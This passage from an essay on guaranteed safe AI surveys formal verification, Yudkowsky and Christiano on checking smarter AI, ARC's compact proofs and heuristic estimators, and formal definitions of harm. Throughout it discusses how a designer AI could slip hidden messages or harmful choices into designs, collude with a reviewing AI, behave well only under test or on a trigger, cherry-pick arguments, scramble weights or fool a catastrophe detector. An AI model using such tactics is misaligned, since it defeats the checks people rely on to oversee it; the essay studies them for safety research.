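The second limitation is that the worst threats are too complex to model, and the third is that nobody has the initial data such a model would need. Dickson illustrated both with a machine that makes DNA to order. To prove that the machine never makes anything harmful, someone must determine which sequences are harmful. He argued that predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would require simulating the virus and a whole human body over several years.

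Science was nowhere near being able to simulate a human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, which Dickson thought was perhaps the most advanced simulation of its kind. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated. A simulator would also need to know the body's initial state, and a Google team had just spent years mapping about a millionth of one human brain, producing a map of 1.4 petabytes. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) said in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving DNA safe for humans would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

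Omohundro answered that he and Tegmark had never proposed to work out automatically which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the machine cannot make anything else. Critics had some reason to read the proposal differently, because Tegmark and Omohundro wrote of biochemical designs "provably safe for humans". But the weaker version makes sense, because it only requires a proof about a machine that compares a sequence with a list, which is an ordinary engineering problem. The board would still have to judge which sequences are safe, and its members can make mistakes that no proof will reveal.

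Ammann defends a more ambitious way to determine whether a virus can infect people. She proposes pairing each protein that the virus's genes code for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and modelling how the two interact on a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. A virus has to get into a cell to infect someone, so if no pair lets it in, it cannot infect humans. This question is simpler than exactly how often a patient will cough, which may well depend on every cell in the body.

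The test is conservative, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies. To allow some of them, Ammann would add a stock of antibodies. Laboratories could make a sequence that might enter cells if an antibody against it was already available, and would refuse sequences for which nobody could find one. A monitoring system would look for the dangerous proteins in the environment. She says this is too hard for current science.

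Her sketch avoids Dickson's whole-body simulation and much of his data problem. Predicting exactly what will happen requires exact starting conditions, but a proof that a quantity stays below a limit can often start from a range of conditions. The sketch doesn't prove that a sequence is harmless, though. A virus that destroys the wheat harvest can kill a great many people without entering a human cell, and Dickson himself mentioned that someone could insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA, bypassing the surface proteins. Each known route can have its own conservative test, but proving a sequence harmless would also require ruling out the routes nobody has thought of.

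Dickson's other example, proving that a chatbot never misinforms anyone, has no such simple test. The proof would need a model of what people do with the chatbot's answers, which they may post online or put into a speech. Even a genuine photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context. Ammann offers no conservative model for this case, and says that guaranteed safe AI is not a promising way to make chatbots safe, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally.

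Dickson also accused supporters of promising certainty. He wrote that a guarantee that a DNA machine makes a dangerous pathogen no more than 1% of the time would be much less interesting than a guarantee that it never does. Ammann calls this a false choice, since people can also prove an upper limit on a probability, for instance that a component has at most a 1% chance of overheating. Ammann is right that guarantees can be probabilistic, but a limit that is fine for overheating can be much too high when there is an attacker. Someone who has a 1% chance of getting a pathogen on each attempt has about a 63% chance of getting at least one in 100 independent attempts. For the worst dangers, the limit therefore has to be tiny and has to hold even when somebody is trying to get around the safeguards.

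### From the proof to the machine

The fifth limitation is that even if the DNA machine comes with a valid proof, its owner can't tell whether the machine in the laboratory is the one the proof describes. The factory may have made a mistake, or someone may have added a backdoor. Taking the machine apart to compare every wire with the design would be impractical and would create other security risks. A customer who uses an AI over the internet can't inspect anything. Dickson thought that guarantees would need continuous physical inspections, which the leading AI companies were unlikely to allow.

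Ammann's reply is to have the hardware identify the program it is running. In a typical scheme, a chip holds a secret key that its owner can't read. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the program it has loaded, which would change if even one instruction did, and signs the fingerprint with the key. A remote customer can then check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the program in the proof.

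This deals with swapped software but not with a compromised chip, and Ammann acknowledges that people also have to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware. The problem was still open in May 2026. Ammann's thesis for the ARIA programme lists things that need further work, including how someone who didn't produce a proof can know that it "actually pertains to the system in question".

The objection most weakens the hope that rival countries or companies will rely on each other's proofs. It matters less for the basic plan, in which the designer hands over an architecture and people build the system themselves, because they know which program they checked and which one they loaded. They still have to trust their chip suppliers, as they would with any other method of making AI safe.

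### Whether AI help comes too late

Dickson agreed that AI was getting better at proving theorems, but he thought the hard part came earlier, in writing the models and specifications. Experts had already put millions of hours into physics, biology and brain mapping without producing the kind of models a proof would need, and an AI as good as a human expert would only add one more expert. He therefore expected serious help with the main AI threats to arrive only with superintelligence, if at all, and by then it would be too late.

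Ammann expected help much sooner. She noted that language models' success rate on miniF2F, a set of formally stated math problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. She also expected AI to help with the models by suggesting missing parts and finding surprising consequences that show experts where a draft is wrong. She would not leave the modeling entirely to AI, since a misaligned system could plant errors.

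AI has progressed faster on proofs and software than Dickson predicted, and without superintelligence. *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025) reports that AI's success rate at verifying programs in Dafny, a language designed for verification, rose from 68% to 96% in twelve months. By October 2026 AI was also writing machine-checked proofs of conjectures that had been open for decades. This progress could also help against AI cyberattacks, one of the serious AI threats, because verified software has fewer flaws to exploit.

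Progress has been slower on the part of the job that Dickson considered hard. *Benchmarks for AI-assisted Formal Verification*, a seminar announcement from March 2026, describes a large collection of test problems in which the AI receives the specification and has to write the program and the proof. Success on these problems shows little about whether an AI can help decide what the specification should be. That same spring, Ammann's programme was still trying to extend the kinds of system that people can model formally. Dickson's doubts about models of bodies and minds have so far held up.

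His doubts were more convincing than the reason he gave for them. If an AI is as good as an expert, people can run many copies of it. Ten thousand copies working day and night would put in a million hours in just over four days, so past human effort is a poor guide to what they could do. Laboratory work is a better reason for caution. Finding out what a protein does or how a brain is wired requires measurements, and adding more analysts doesn't make cells grow faster.

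### Outputs that nobody can check

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that people could check anything important that a much smarter AI gives them. He founded, with others, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on AI risk long before most researchers took it seriously. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists dozens of reasons to expect that a powerful AI would kill everyone. Several concern what he calls a pivotal act, a step big enough to end the danger from other AI projects.

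Yudkowsky argues that there is "no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable" and safe to use once checked. If people could already carry out a pivotal act, they wouldn't need the AI. So the AI must know something they don't, namely that certain actions lead to the result they want. But then people can't work out from their own knowledge what else those actions will do.

He compares the situation to showing someone in the thirteenth century the complete design of an air conditioner. They could follow every part of the drawing and still not understand why cold air comes out, because the machine relies on physical laws they have never heard of.

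Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that this is probably wrong and certainly overconfident. He wrote that in practical research, verifying work is "much, much easier than generation" in virtually every field. He also argued that AI could lower the risk through many smaller contributions, such as advances in alignment research, before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, so no single act has to save the world.

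Christiano mostly asserted these points without arguing for them, and everyday experience only partly supports him. A scientist can take a year to write a paper that a colleague judges in an afternoon. But psychologists spent years building on published results that later failed to replicate, even though most of the researchers were honest. Evaluation is easy when the standard of success is clear, but much harder when experts still disagree about what that standard should be.

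Formal proof is the strongest case for Christiano's side. The theorem covers every situation in the model, so nobody has to foresee what the designer's architecture will do in each one. A proof checker also avoids another of Yudkowsky's worries. He expects that if people set one superintelligence to review another's designs, the two could strike a deal and share the proceeds. A proof checker is a few hundred lines of code that apply rules of logic, and it has no goals that such a deal could serve.

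His argument applies again to the model. People in the thirteenth century could have had a valid proof that the air conditioner was harmless according to their own physics, but it would not have covered any effects that their physics left out. Ammann concedes the extreme case and limits her approach to AI that could not discover and exploit new physical principles just by thinking about them.

Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an older thought experiment from a website about AI alignment, considers how useful an AI would be if its outputs were completely checkable. A sealed AI tries to prove theorems that people have chosen in advance. A checker reduces each proof to a yes or a no, and the proof is destroyed unread. The sceptic in the article's dialogue agrees that this might be safe but thinks it useless for alignment, because researchers seldom know exactly which theorem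 they need. They would like the AI to propose both a design and the theorem to go with it, but that would give it plenty of room to slip in something harmful.

*A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* answers the charge of uselessness by listing applications, though its author expected only two or three to be practical with the systems that people would build before AI transforms the world. Although people choose the theorem, the plan lets the designer choose the architecture, which is the extra freedom that worries the sceptic.

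To limit hidden messages of this kind, Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution meets the specification and a second proof that no other solution does. The AI can then give only the one correct answer or none, so it can convey at most one bit of information. Where requiring a unique solution is too strict, people can instead limit the number of acceptable solutions. If there are 1,024, the AI's choice among them conveys at most ten bits.

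This works well for a question with a narrow answer, such as the cheapest safe schedule for a set of power stations, but there is no unique safe architecture for an AI. If a design includes a million yes-or-no choices that don't affect the theorem, the designer can make them however it likes. Yudkowsky's argument means that the theorem has to cover everything people care about, because the designer controls the rest. It doesn't show that the plan must fail, since people never have to check the whole design by eye.

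### What the concessions leave

Hatfield-Dodds objects to three ways of promoting formal verification for AI, though he does not oppose verification itself, and his library can use it to check programs. One is trying to prove properties of a large model's weights. He says that even a model with a few billion weights is far too big for existing tools, and that a proof that treats a computer's rounded numbers as exact is irrelevant to the real machine. Ammann largely agrees, and Omohundro agrees at least about the kind of network used in language models. Both answer that the guarantee should come from a gatekeeper that checks what the network proposes.

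This leads him to object that a proof relying on a world model has only "moved" the problem, since somebody must then show that the model matches reality. He would rather have the same people list the threats directly and ask why each would or wouldn't materialise. Ammann gives the usual reply that her approach at least puts its assumptions in writing. The two positions are closer than they sound, because writing a sound model also requires a good list of threats.

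Finally, Hatfield-Dodds argues against using AI only to write verified software, in place of general AI systems. He doubts that explicit code can compete with machine learning at what machine learning does best. He also thinks the arrangement would be unstable, because anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer.

In reply to the point about competition, Tegmark conjectures that the share of its knowledge a mind can write down as code grows with intelligence, and that a near-superintelligent AI could export most of what matters into verified programs. He reasons from the fact that cats can't write down any of what they know, while people can write down a modest part. People only partly support the conjecture, since they are far cleverer than cats and still can't write down how they recognise a face. To deal with the loop, Omohundro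 proposes infrastructure that acts only when given a proof, but it would have to be in place nearly everywhere before it could stop a determined user.

By the end of her post, Ammann has limited her approach to quite a narrow set of problems. It suits fields that scientists understand well and that aren't chaotic, such as electricity grids and supply chains. It is a poor fit where the outcome depends on what particular individuals do, unless their behaviour averages out over a large group. She argues that many narrow applications could still add up to something general, and that verified software and hardware would protect society against hostile AI even if nothing else worked.

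Hatfield-Dodds complained in a comment on the post that advocates talk about closed, well-understood fields when the question is whether proofs are feasible, and about the dangers of general AI when the question is why proofs matter. He called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. He had already proposed a bet on a modest demonstration, a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. He would win if nobody had produced a verified design and at least three working copies by the end of 2026. Another commenter objected that the research was too new to be called vaporware, since the main paper was less than a year old and several funded projects were under way.

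The complaint about shifting ground is the most damaging one for a designer AI, though it is not among Dickson's five limitations. Ammann's replies are good within the limits she sets, but the full plan falls outside them. It calls for a general AI system, which would presumably talk to people, and a proof that it will never harm them. This involves both natural language and the behaviour of individuals, which she says her approach handles badly. Her replies support a smaller plan, in which people ask the designer AI for a grid controller, a verified operating system or a gatekeeper for one kind of action, and write the constraint in terms that engineers in that field already use.

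## The case for arguments weaker than proof

Even supporters of guaranteed safe AI mostly accept that full proofs about the weights of a large language model are infeasible. Some researchers think other methods could establish less than such proofs but more than ordinary testing, which uses only a network's inputs and outputs. These methods also use the network's internal structure, so they depend on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what algorithm a trained network's weights carry out.

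A compact proof is certain but establishes a weaker conclusion, whereas a heuristic argument gives a sharper estimate without certainty. Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded the main work on compact proofs and is developing heuristic arguments itself.

### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, chose a task simple enough to compare short proofs with an exhaustive one. A network reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and should output the largest. They trained 151 copies of a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the networks behind language models, from different random starting points. On average, the copies were right on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

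The input is four numbers with 64 possible values each, so there are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running a network on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is, but each extra number would multiply the number of inputs by 64. A shorter proof has to use knowledge of how the network works.

All 151 networks work in much the same way. A step called attention gives each of the four numbers a share of influence, and a number gets about 3.4 times the share of a number one smaller. The network then copies the numbers to its output in proportion to their shares. If the input is 10, 11, 12 and 13, the 13 gets about 71% of the influence, so the network outputs 13.

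Because the output is a mixture, a proof can skip most inputs. In the input 5, 20, 50, 7, for example, the 7 has a special role because the network makes its prediction from the last position. If the network answers 50 when the other places contain only 5s and 50s, and also when they contain only 20s and 50s, then it must also answer 50 when they contain 5, 20 and 50. A proof therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers.

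Still shorter proofs lump together all numbers well below the largest, and replace the full table of attention values with the simple rule that bigger numbers get more. Wherever the rule leaves something out, the proof assumes the worst. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, and these four show the trade-off, averaged over the 151 networks:

| Proof strategy | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
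|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also lump small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder handling of sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ in how they handle a sum of two terms that depend on the same number. Suppose the first term is 5 when the last number in the input is 7 and 0 when it is 8, while the second term is 0 when that number is 7 and 5 when it is 8. The sum is 5 in both cases. A crude proof takes the lowest value of each term separately and concludes only that the sum is at least 0. The better proof moves most of the dependence on the shared number into one term, which doubles the guarantee with about the same amount of computation.

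A better understanding of the network also helped tighten the guarantee at a fixed proof length. The more closely the simple rule about attention fitted one of the 151 networks, the tighter its guarantee tended to be. The researchers also tried the approach on 604 more networks with inputs of other lengths. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists later work on the method by teams under Wu in 2024 and Jaburi in 2025, and recommends it as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism, because a good explanation yields a short proof with a tight bound.

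This method works well when the designer is untrusted. Each proof combines a program that calculates a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights with a general argument that the program never overstates any network's accuracy. People need to check the argument only once. If the designer gives a false account of how its network works, the bound will be weak but still true.

The bounds were weak even with faithful explanations. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows an error on one input in 21, although the networks actually failed on about one in 1,250. Such a bound is far too loose to rule out a rare disaster. The networks also lacked several standard parts of a language model.

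#### Why small errors add up

The looseness grows with depth. Suppose each value in a network is the sum of 100 values from the previous layer, each multiplied by 0.1 or −0.1, and each of those 100 values may be off by a small amount e. If the errors have random signs, they mostly cancel and the sum is off by about e, but if they all shift the sum in the same direction, it is off by 10e. After four such layers, the typical error is still about e, but a proof that doesn't account for the cancellation has to allow for 10,000e.

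Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they simplified each of the matrices that together determine attention. The individual errors were small, but the worst-case bound on their combined effect was orders of magnitude larger than the actual effect, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation, at least for humans, of why such errors don't accumulate. One remedy they suggest is to estimate the typical effect, as heuristic arguments do, instead of bounding the worst case.

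### Estimates that later arguments can revise

Mathematicians often have good reasons to believe things they can't prove. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) tried to formalize one common kind of reason so that a computer could evaluate it. When people know the probabilities of two events but nothing about how the events are related, they multiply the probabilities to estimate the chance that both happen, and revise the estimate if they later find a connection.

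Prime numbers show how this works. About one in 9.2 numbers near 10,000 is prime. Treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent gives an estimate that about 12 in every thousand numbers of that size begin a pair of primes two apart. But a prime of that size is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, which makes it twice as likely to be prime. Other connections lower the estimate. Together, the known corrections raise the initial estimate by about 30%, to nearly 16 in every thousand.

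The same first step also predicts 12 pairs of primes one apart in every thousand numbers near 10,000. But either x or x + 1 is even, so there are no such pairs in that range. The method's probabilities account for chance but not for a connection that everyone has missed, so until somebody noticed this one, the method would have given a probability of 1 that infinitely many such pairs exist.

ARC uses small logic circuits as a simple stand-in for neural networks. One circuit takes three random bits. Two gates inside it each output 1 for three of the eight possible combinations of bits, and the whole circuit outputs 1 when exactly one of those gates does. If the gates were independent, this would happen with probability 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8, or about 47%. But they share an input, and both output 1 for two of the eight combinations. Each gate therefore outputs 1 alone for only one combination,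 so the true probability is 2/8, or 25%.

A proof checker establishes nothing about a claim until it receives a valid proof. Christiano and colleagues want a program, called a heuristic estimator, that would always return a best guess based on whatever arguments people have given it so far. They listed six properties it should have, such as never contradicting a proof it has received, and knew of no estimator with all six. One of their candidates could estimate the average of a squared quantity as −1.2, although a square can't be negative.

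### Estimating rare failures

The main use ARC has in mind is estimating how often an AI will do something terrible. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) defines the problem as estimating the probability that an output has a given property, for a specified distribution of inputs and a property that a program can test. Taking n random samples works for probabilities well above 1/n. If the probability is far below 1/n, the sample will nearly always contain no such outputs, so it can't distinguish 10^-10 from 10^-20.

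Knowledge of the network's structure could get around this limit. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, from 2025, describes a catastrophe that requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10^-18. Estimating the three probabilities separately would take about three million samples, while observing the catastrophe itself would take around 10^18.

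Even a tiny probability of bad behaviour matters because circumstances change. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests before then might never trigger the bad behaviour, which could become common afterwards.

Examining a network's internals has not yet proved to be the better method for language models in practice. In the experiments Hilton described, on transformers with one to four layers, methods that did this beat plain sampling but lost to black-box methods. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) splits a rare event into a sequence of less rare steps. If each of nine steps is reached from the previous one a tenth of the time, the final event has a probability of one in a billion, but nobody has to estimate a probability lower than one in ten. This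 approach helps less if the dangerous behaviour depends on an exact password, because almost-correct passwords may give no sign of it.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) would use its estimates in training. Developers would build a detector that labels outputs as catastrophic or not, perhaps from a group of GPT-5 models that investigate each case. They would then train the main model to minimize the estimated probability of a catastrophic output. Developers would not have to define harm in formal logic, but ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could find ways to fool it.

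### Does every coincidence have an explanation?

A heuristic argument can explain a network's behaviour only if that behaviour has an explanation. ARC hopes it does, based on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would look for a reason and expect to find one.

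Eric Neyman turned this into a precise conjecture in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). It concerns reversible circuits, which map strings of 3n bits to strings of the same length, with no two inputs giving the same output. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each would have a one in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about a thousand of them should. The chance that none does is about e^-1024, or one in 10^445. Some circuits, such as one that flips every bit, do have this property, but their structure explains why.

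The conjecture is that a fast program can recognise such structure when given the circuit and a reasonably short piece of advice pointing it out. The program would accept every circuit with the property, given the right advice for that circuit, but would reject 99% of random circuits whatever the advice.

This is weaker than requiring proofs, because the program may also accept some circuits that lack the property. If the 99% were 100%, every circuit with the property would have a short proof of it. That would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

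It would also be an outrageous coincidence for a network with random weights to predict text well, so by the same intuition a language model's success should have an explanation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't expect people to understand the explanation. It could be as large and unreadable as the network, as long as an algorithm can use it. If the conjecture is false, ARC might lose confidence that networks are explainable in this sense and change direction.

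Even if the conjecture is true, finding the explanation could be impractically slow. In *Returning to ARC*, written in 2026 when he came back as executive director, Christiano says he thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he puts the chance that finding them is not much harder than training the network at "less than 50-50". He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

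### Competing with random sampling

In 2025 ARC set itself a clearer target, which was to produce "mechanistic" estimates that are at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the rule of thumb is that an estimate may never rely on the assumption that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

Suppose a network reads 100 bits, and a simple analysis suggests that its average output is 0. People try 100 inputs, and the network outputs 1 every time. Anyone using sampling would conclude that the average is close to 1. Under the rule, a mechanistic estimator would count only the 100 known cases and return 100/2^100, which is practically zero, until somebody supplied a structural reason for the 1s. This seems unreasonable if the network is harmless, but it is a sensible precaution if training may have produced a network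 that behaves well only when it is being tested.

By late 2025, the Alignment Research Center had matched sampling on some purely mathematical problems, such as estimating how much of a sphere satisfies a set of random linear conditions. It also had an algorithm that matched sampling in experiments on networks with random weights, but only a sketch of a proof that it would do so in general. The full proof followed in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). The paper covers multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a basic type of neural network, with random weights. Its method estimates a network's average output over random inputs without running any input through the network.

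The method starts with the known distribution of the inputs, calculates the averages and correlations of the values in the next layer, and continues layer by layer to the output. It can also track higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the values depart from a bell curve. Tracking more of them takes more computation but gives a more accurate answer.

For a network with n values in each layer, sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε² to get an error of about ε. Wu and colleagues proved that their best method needs time proportional to only n/ε², making it about n times faster. The theorem assumes that the number of layers is fixed, that ε is sufficiently small, and that each layer applies polynomial functions to its values. The experiments used ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, which the theorem doesn't cover. With four hidden layers of width 256, the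 method still beat sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

The new method's advantage over sampling was greater for rare events. Drawing a million samples tells you almost nothing about events much rarer than one in a million. With a similar amount of arithmetic, the new method could sometimes estimate a probability of one in 100 million to within 30%, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*.

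The estimates can beat sampling that uses the same number of arithmetic operations. On a real computer the method was often slower, because nobody had seriously optimised the code. It also gets worse as networks get deeper. AIcrowd, which is running a contest with the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to improve such estimates, describes the method as breaking down in deeper networks. The later rounds of the contest have at least $100,000 in prizes, according to ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*.

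The bigger gap is between random networks and trained ones. In a wide random network, the higher-order statistics are mostly small, so an estimate that leaves them out loses little accuracy. Training can make particular ones important, and an estimator would need information about which ones to include. In 2025 ARC had made progress on networks with two layers of weights where only the second was trained, but had not solved even that case. Christiano points out that nobody can predict from GPT-5.6's weights how often it will solve simple maths problems without running it.

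The random case was still worth solving first, because every network starts with random weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares it to the base case of a proof by induction. The next step would be to update the advice each time training changes the weights. But *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher's personal account, says that ARC has yet to find a non-trivial example of learned structure that it fully understands, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

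### When the designer supplies the argument

Unlike a valid proof, a heuristic argument can be more or less reliable depending on who wrote it. Christiano and colleagues showed how a dishonest author could mislead an estimator without making a false statement.

Suppose people want the sum of 100 numbers, each of which is 1 or −1 and takes a long time to calculate. Half are 1, so the sum is 0. The estimate with no information is also 0. The designer calculates all 100 numbers but hands over only the 50 that equal 1. Every calculation is correct, but a reasonable estimator adds up the numbers it receives, counts the rest as 0, and returns 50.

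A second AI that argues the other side may not fix this. Suppose there are 90 numbers, 30 equal to 2 and 60 equal to −1, so the sum is again 0. Two debaters take turns, one revealing only 2s and the other only −1s. After 30 turns each, the estimate is 30, because each argument for a high total moves the estimate twice as far as each argument for a low one. For some infinite sums, the estimate grows without limit even though the true total is finite.

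The 2022 paper concludes that anyone who uses arguments from an untrusted source must also consider how the source chose them. An estimator that receives only the arguments can't do this. Christiano and colleagues hoped that this problem arose only for badly behaved quantities, and that for most questions one good argument could be enough to get the estimate right, no matter how many misleading ones came with it. They had no estimator that did this, and wrote that if cherry-picked arguments could mislead an estimator about quantities in general, the whole project would be in question.

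The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) more recent approach avoids getting the explanation from an adversary. In the version ARC calls "train and explain", a separate algorithm runs alongside training and records the network's structure as it forms, taking about as long as training does. The estimator doesn't check the resulting explanation. ARC considered requiring a check, but thinks it could multiply the running time by the number of weights, which would be infeasible for a network with billions of them.

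Another reason to watch training is that a designer might scramble the network's weights. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. The Alignment Research Center's researcher concedes that analysis of the finished network could fail completely if its weights were scrambled this way. The theorem for random networks wouldn't help, because it concerns the average error over random weights and allows large errors on the particular weights a designer might choose.

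To use heuristic arguments, people would therefore have to refuse finished weights from the designer. They could accept an architecture and a training procedure, then train the network themselves and run the explaining algorithm during training. ARC conjectures that a suitable explaining algorithm exists for every training procedure, but each procedure may need a different one, and somebody has to find it. If the designer is the only one who can, people are again relying on an explanation from the designer that they can't check.

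## Can "do not harm humans" be written as a formal constraint?

To prove formally that a system obeys "do not harm humans", someone has to express the rule as a formula in the variables of a world model. The formula could list the states that people must never end up in, or compare how people fare with how they would otherwise have fared. Another option is to prove a narrower property, such as that nobody can access a machine without valid credentials. The Alignment Research Center would use a detector, rather than a formula, to determine which outputs count as catastrophic.

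### Forbidden states

A list of harmful states might include being dead, injured or in pain. The constraint has to require that the system doesn't cause these states. If it required that nobody ever be in them, no design would pass, because people die every day whatever an AI does.

Even then, a list of terrible states forbids some good actions and permits some bad ones. It would forbid dentistry, which causes pain, but permit a thief to take half of somebody's lottery winnings, because the victim is still rich. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) uses the lottery case to argue that harm is a comparison between how well off the victim is and how well off they would have been without the theft.

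### Worse off than otherwise

"Counterfactual Harm" uses as its main example a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, so a rule based only on survival would rate them equally. But treatment 1 kills nobody, while half of the patients killed by treatment 2, or 10% of all patients, would have survived without treatment.

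The definition measures this difference. Let a be the action taken, x the circumstances, y the outcome and U the person's utility, a number for how well off the person is. Let ā be a default action and y* an outcome it might have produced. The harm is then

h(a, x, y) = Σ over y* of P(y* under ā | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

Harm is the person's expected loss, given what actually happened, across the outcomes where the default would have been better. Benefit is the expected gain across those where it would have been worse. If survival has a utility of 1, death has 0, and the default is no treatment, then treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0 and an expected benefit of 0.3. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1 and an expected benefit of 0.4. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both because both raise survival from 50% to 80%.

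Richens and colleagues prove that training an AI on a score that heavily penalises bad results can't, in general, prevent needless harm. Their theorem covers every score that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the actual outcome, including scores learned from human feedback. It assumes that the AI has at least two alternatives to the default action, and that no action's worst outcome is as good for the person as another action's best. Under these assumptions, for any such score, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which maximising the score is needlessly harmful, meaning that another action would leave the person at least as well off on average, with less expected harm. Retraining the AI in the new conditions doesn't help if the score stays the same.

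The theorem doesn't show that such changes are common, but it does mean that penalizing outcomes isn't enough to fully capture harm. A specification also needs a causal model of what would have happened otherwise.

That model is hard to get from data, because no trial can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. A trial of either treatment would show 50% survival without it and 80% with it, and these figures fit any rate of harm from 0 to 20%. A verifier that has to assume the worst would therefore put the harm of treatment 1 at 20%, unless someone could show from the way the drug works that it never kills.

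### Deaths that would have happened anyway

The comparison also has a loophole that would let an AI kill anyone whom something else was about to kill. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a story in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so by this comparison the heart attack made him no worse off.

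Their definition closes the loophole with a more careful notion of cause. The model gives each outcome a utility u between 0 and 1, and it also contains a default utility, d, against which people judge the outcome. Doing x harms a person if there is an alternative x′ for which two conditions hold:

- H1: the actual outcome o is worse than the default, so u(o) < d.
- H2: doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than some better outcome o′, so u(o) < u(o′).

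The harm is strict if a third condition also holds:

- H3: switching to x′ would not have led to anything worse than o.

Here, "caused" means that x and o both happened, that o′ would have happened if x′ had replaced x while some set of other variables (possibly empty) kept their actual values, and that x contains no superfluous part. In Batman's case, the cannonball did not in fact kill him. With that fact held fixed, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death.

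H3 matters when the alternatives are bad too. A driverless car detects a stationary car that it will hit in eight seconds. Bob, in the driver's seat, would need ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into a fence and injures him. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob but not strictly, since the collision would have hurt him more. Bob objects that he could have swerved clear if the car had warned him. If he is right, and the model includes the warning as a third option, the harm is strict. The verdict depends on which options the model contains, and in the plan the designer might list them.

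Richens and colleagues think this definition counts too much as harm. In their counterexample, a soldier is drowning in view of two enemy snipers. One will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies, as he would have either way. But the definition holds fixed the fact that the first sniper did not shoot. With that fixed, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the officer counts as having harmed him. For cases like Batman's, Richens and colleagues instead count only the effects that run along chosen causal paths. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom to tailor the result.

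Under the definition with H1 and H2, deciding whether harm occurred is also computationally intractable in general. The definition's inventors expect the models to be small in practice, but a model of everyone a powerful AI might affect would be large.

### Who sets the default

Both definitions depend on a default that they don't supply. Suppose a man thinks about giving a friend a set of golf clubs and then keeps them. The friend would have been better off with the clubs, but few people would call this harm. Richens and colleagues avoid classifying it as harm by making "keep the clubs" the default action. Beckers and colleagues do so by setting the default utility at the friend's level without clubs. If the friend is his caddy and has received a new set every season, the default changes and keeping the clubs is a harm. Similarly, a waiter who gets no tip has a complaint in the United States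 but not in some European countries.

The definitions also use a default to determine whether an omission counts as harm. A doctor who ignores clinical guidelines and lets a patient die untreated has harmed the patient because treatment was the default, but a passer-by with no duty of care who does not treat the patient has not harmed them.

ARIA's sample specification limited the chance that an AI would harm someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. This makes inaction the default, and a default action never counts as harmful when harm is measured against it. An AI that runs an electricity grid could therefore stop working in January without violating the specification. If the default were instead that the power stays on, the AI would be responsible for every blackout it could have prevented.

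A default utility avoids this problem but creates others. If a thief takes Bob's last dollar and a friend replaces it, Bob is back at his default level, so H1 fails. To count the theft as harm, someone would have to set his default above what he started with.

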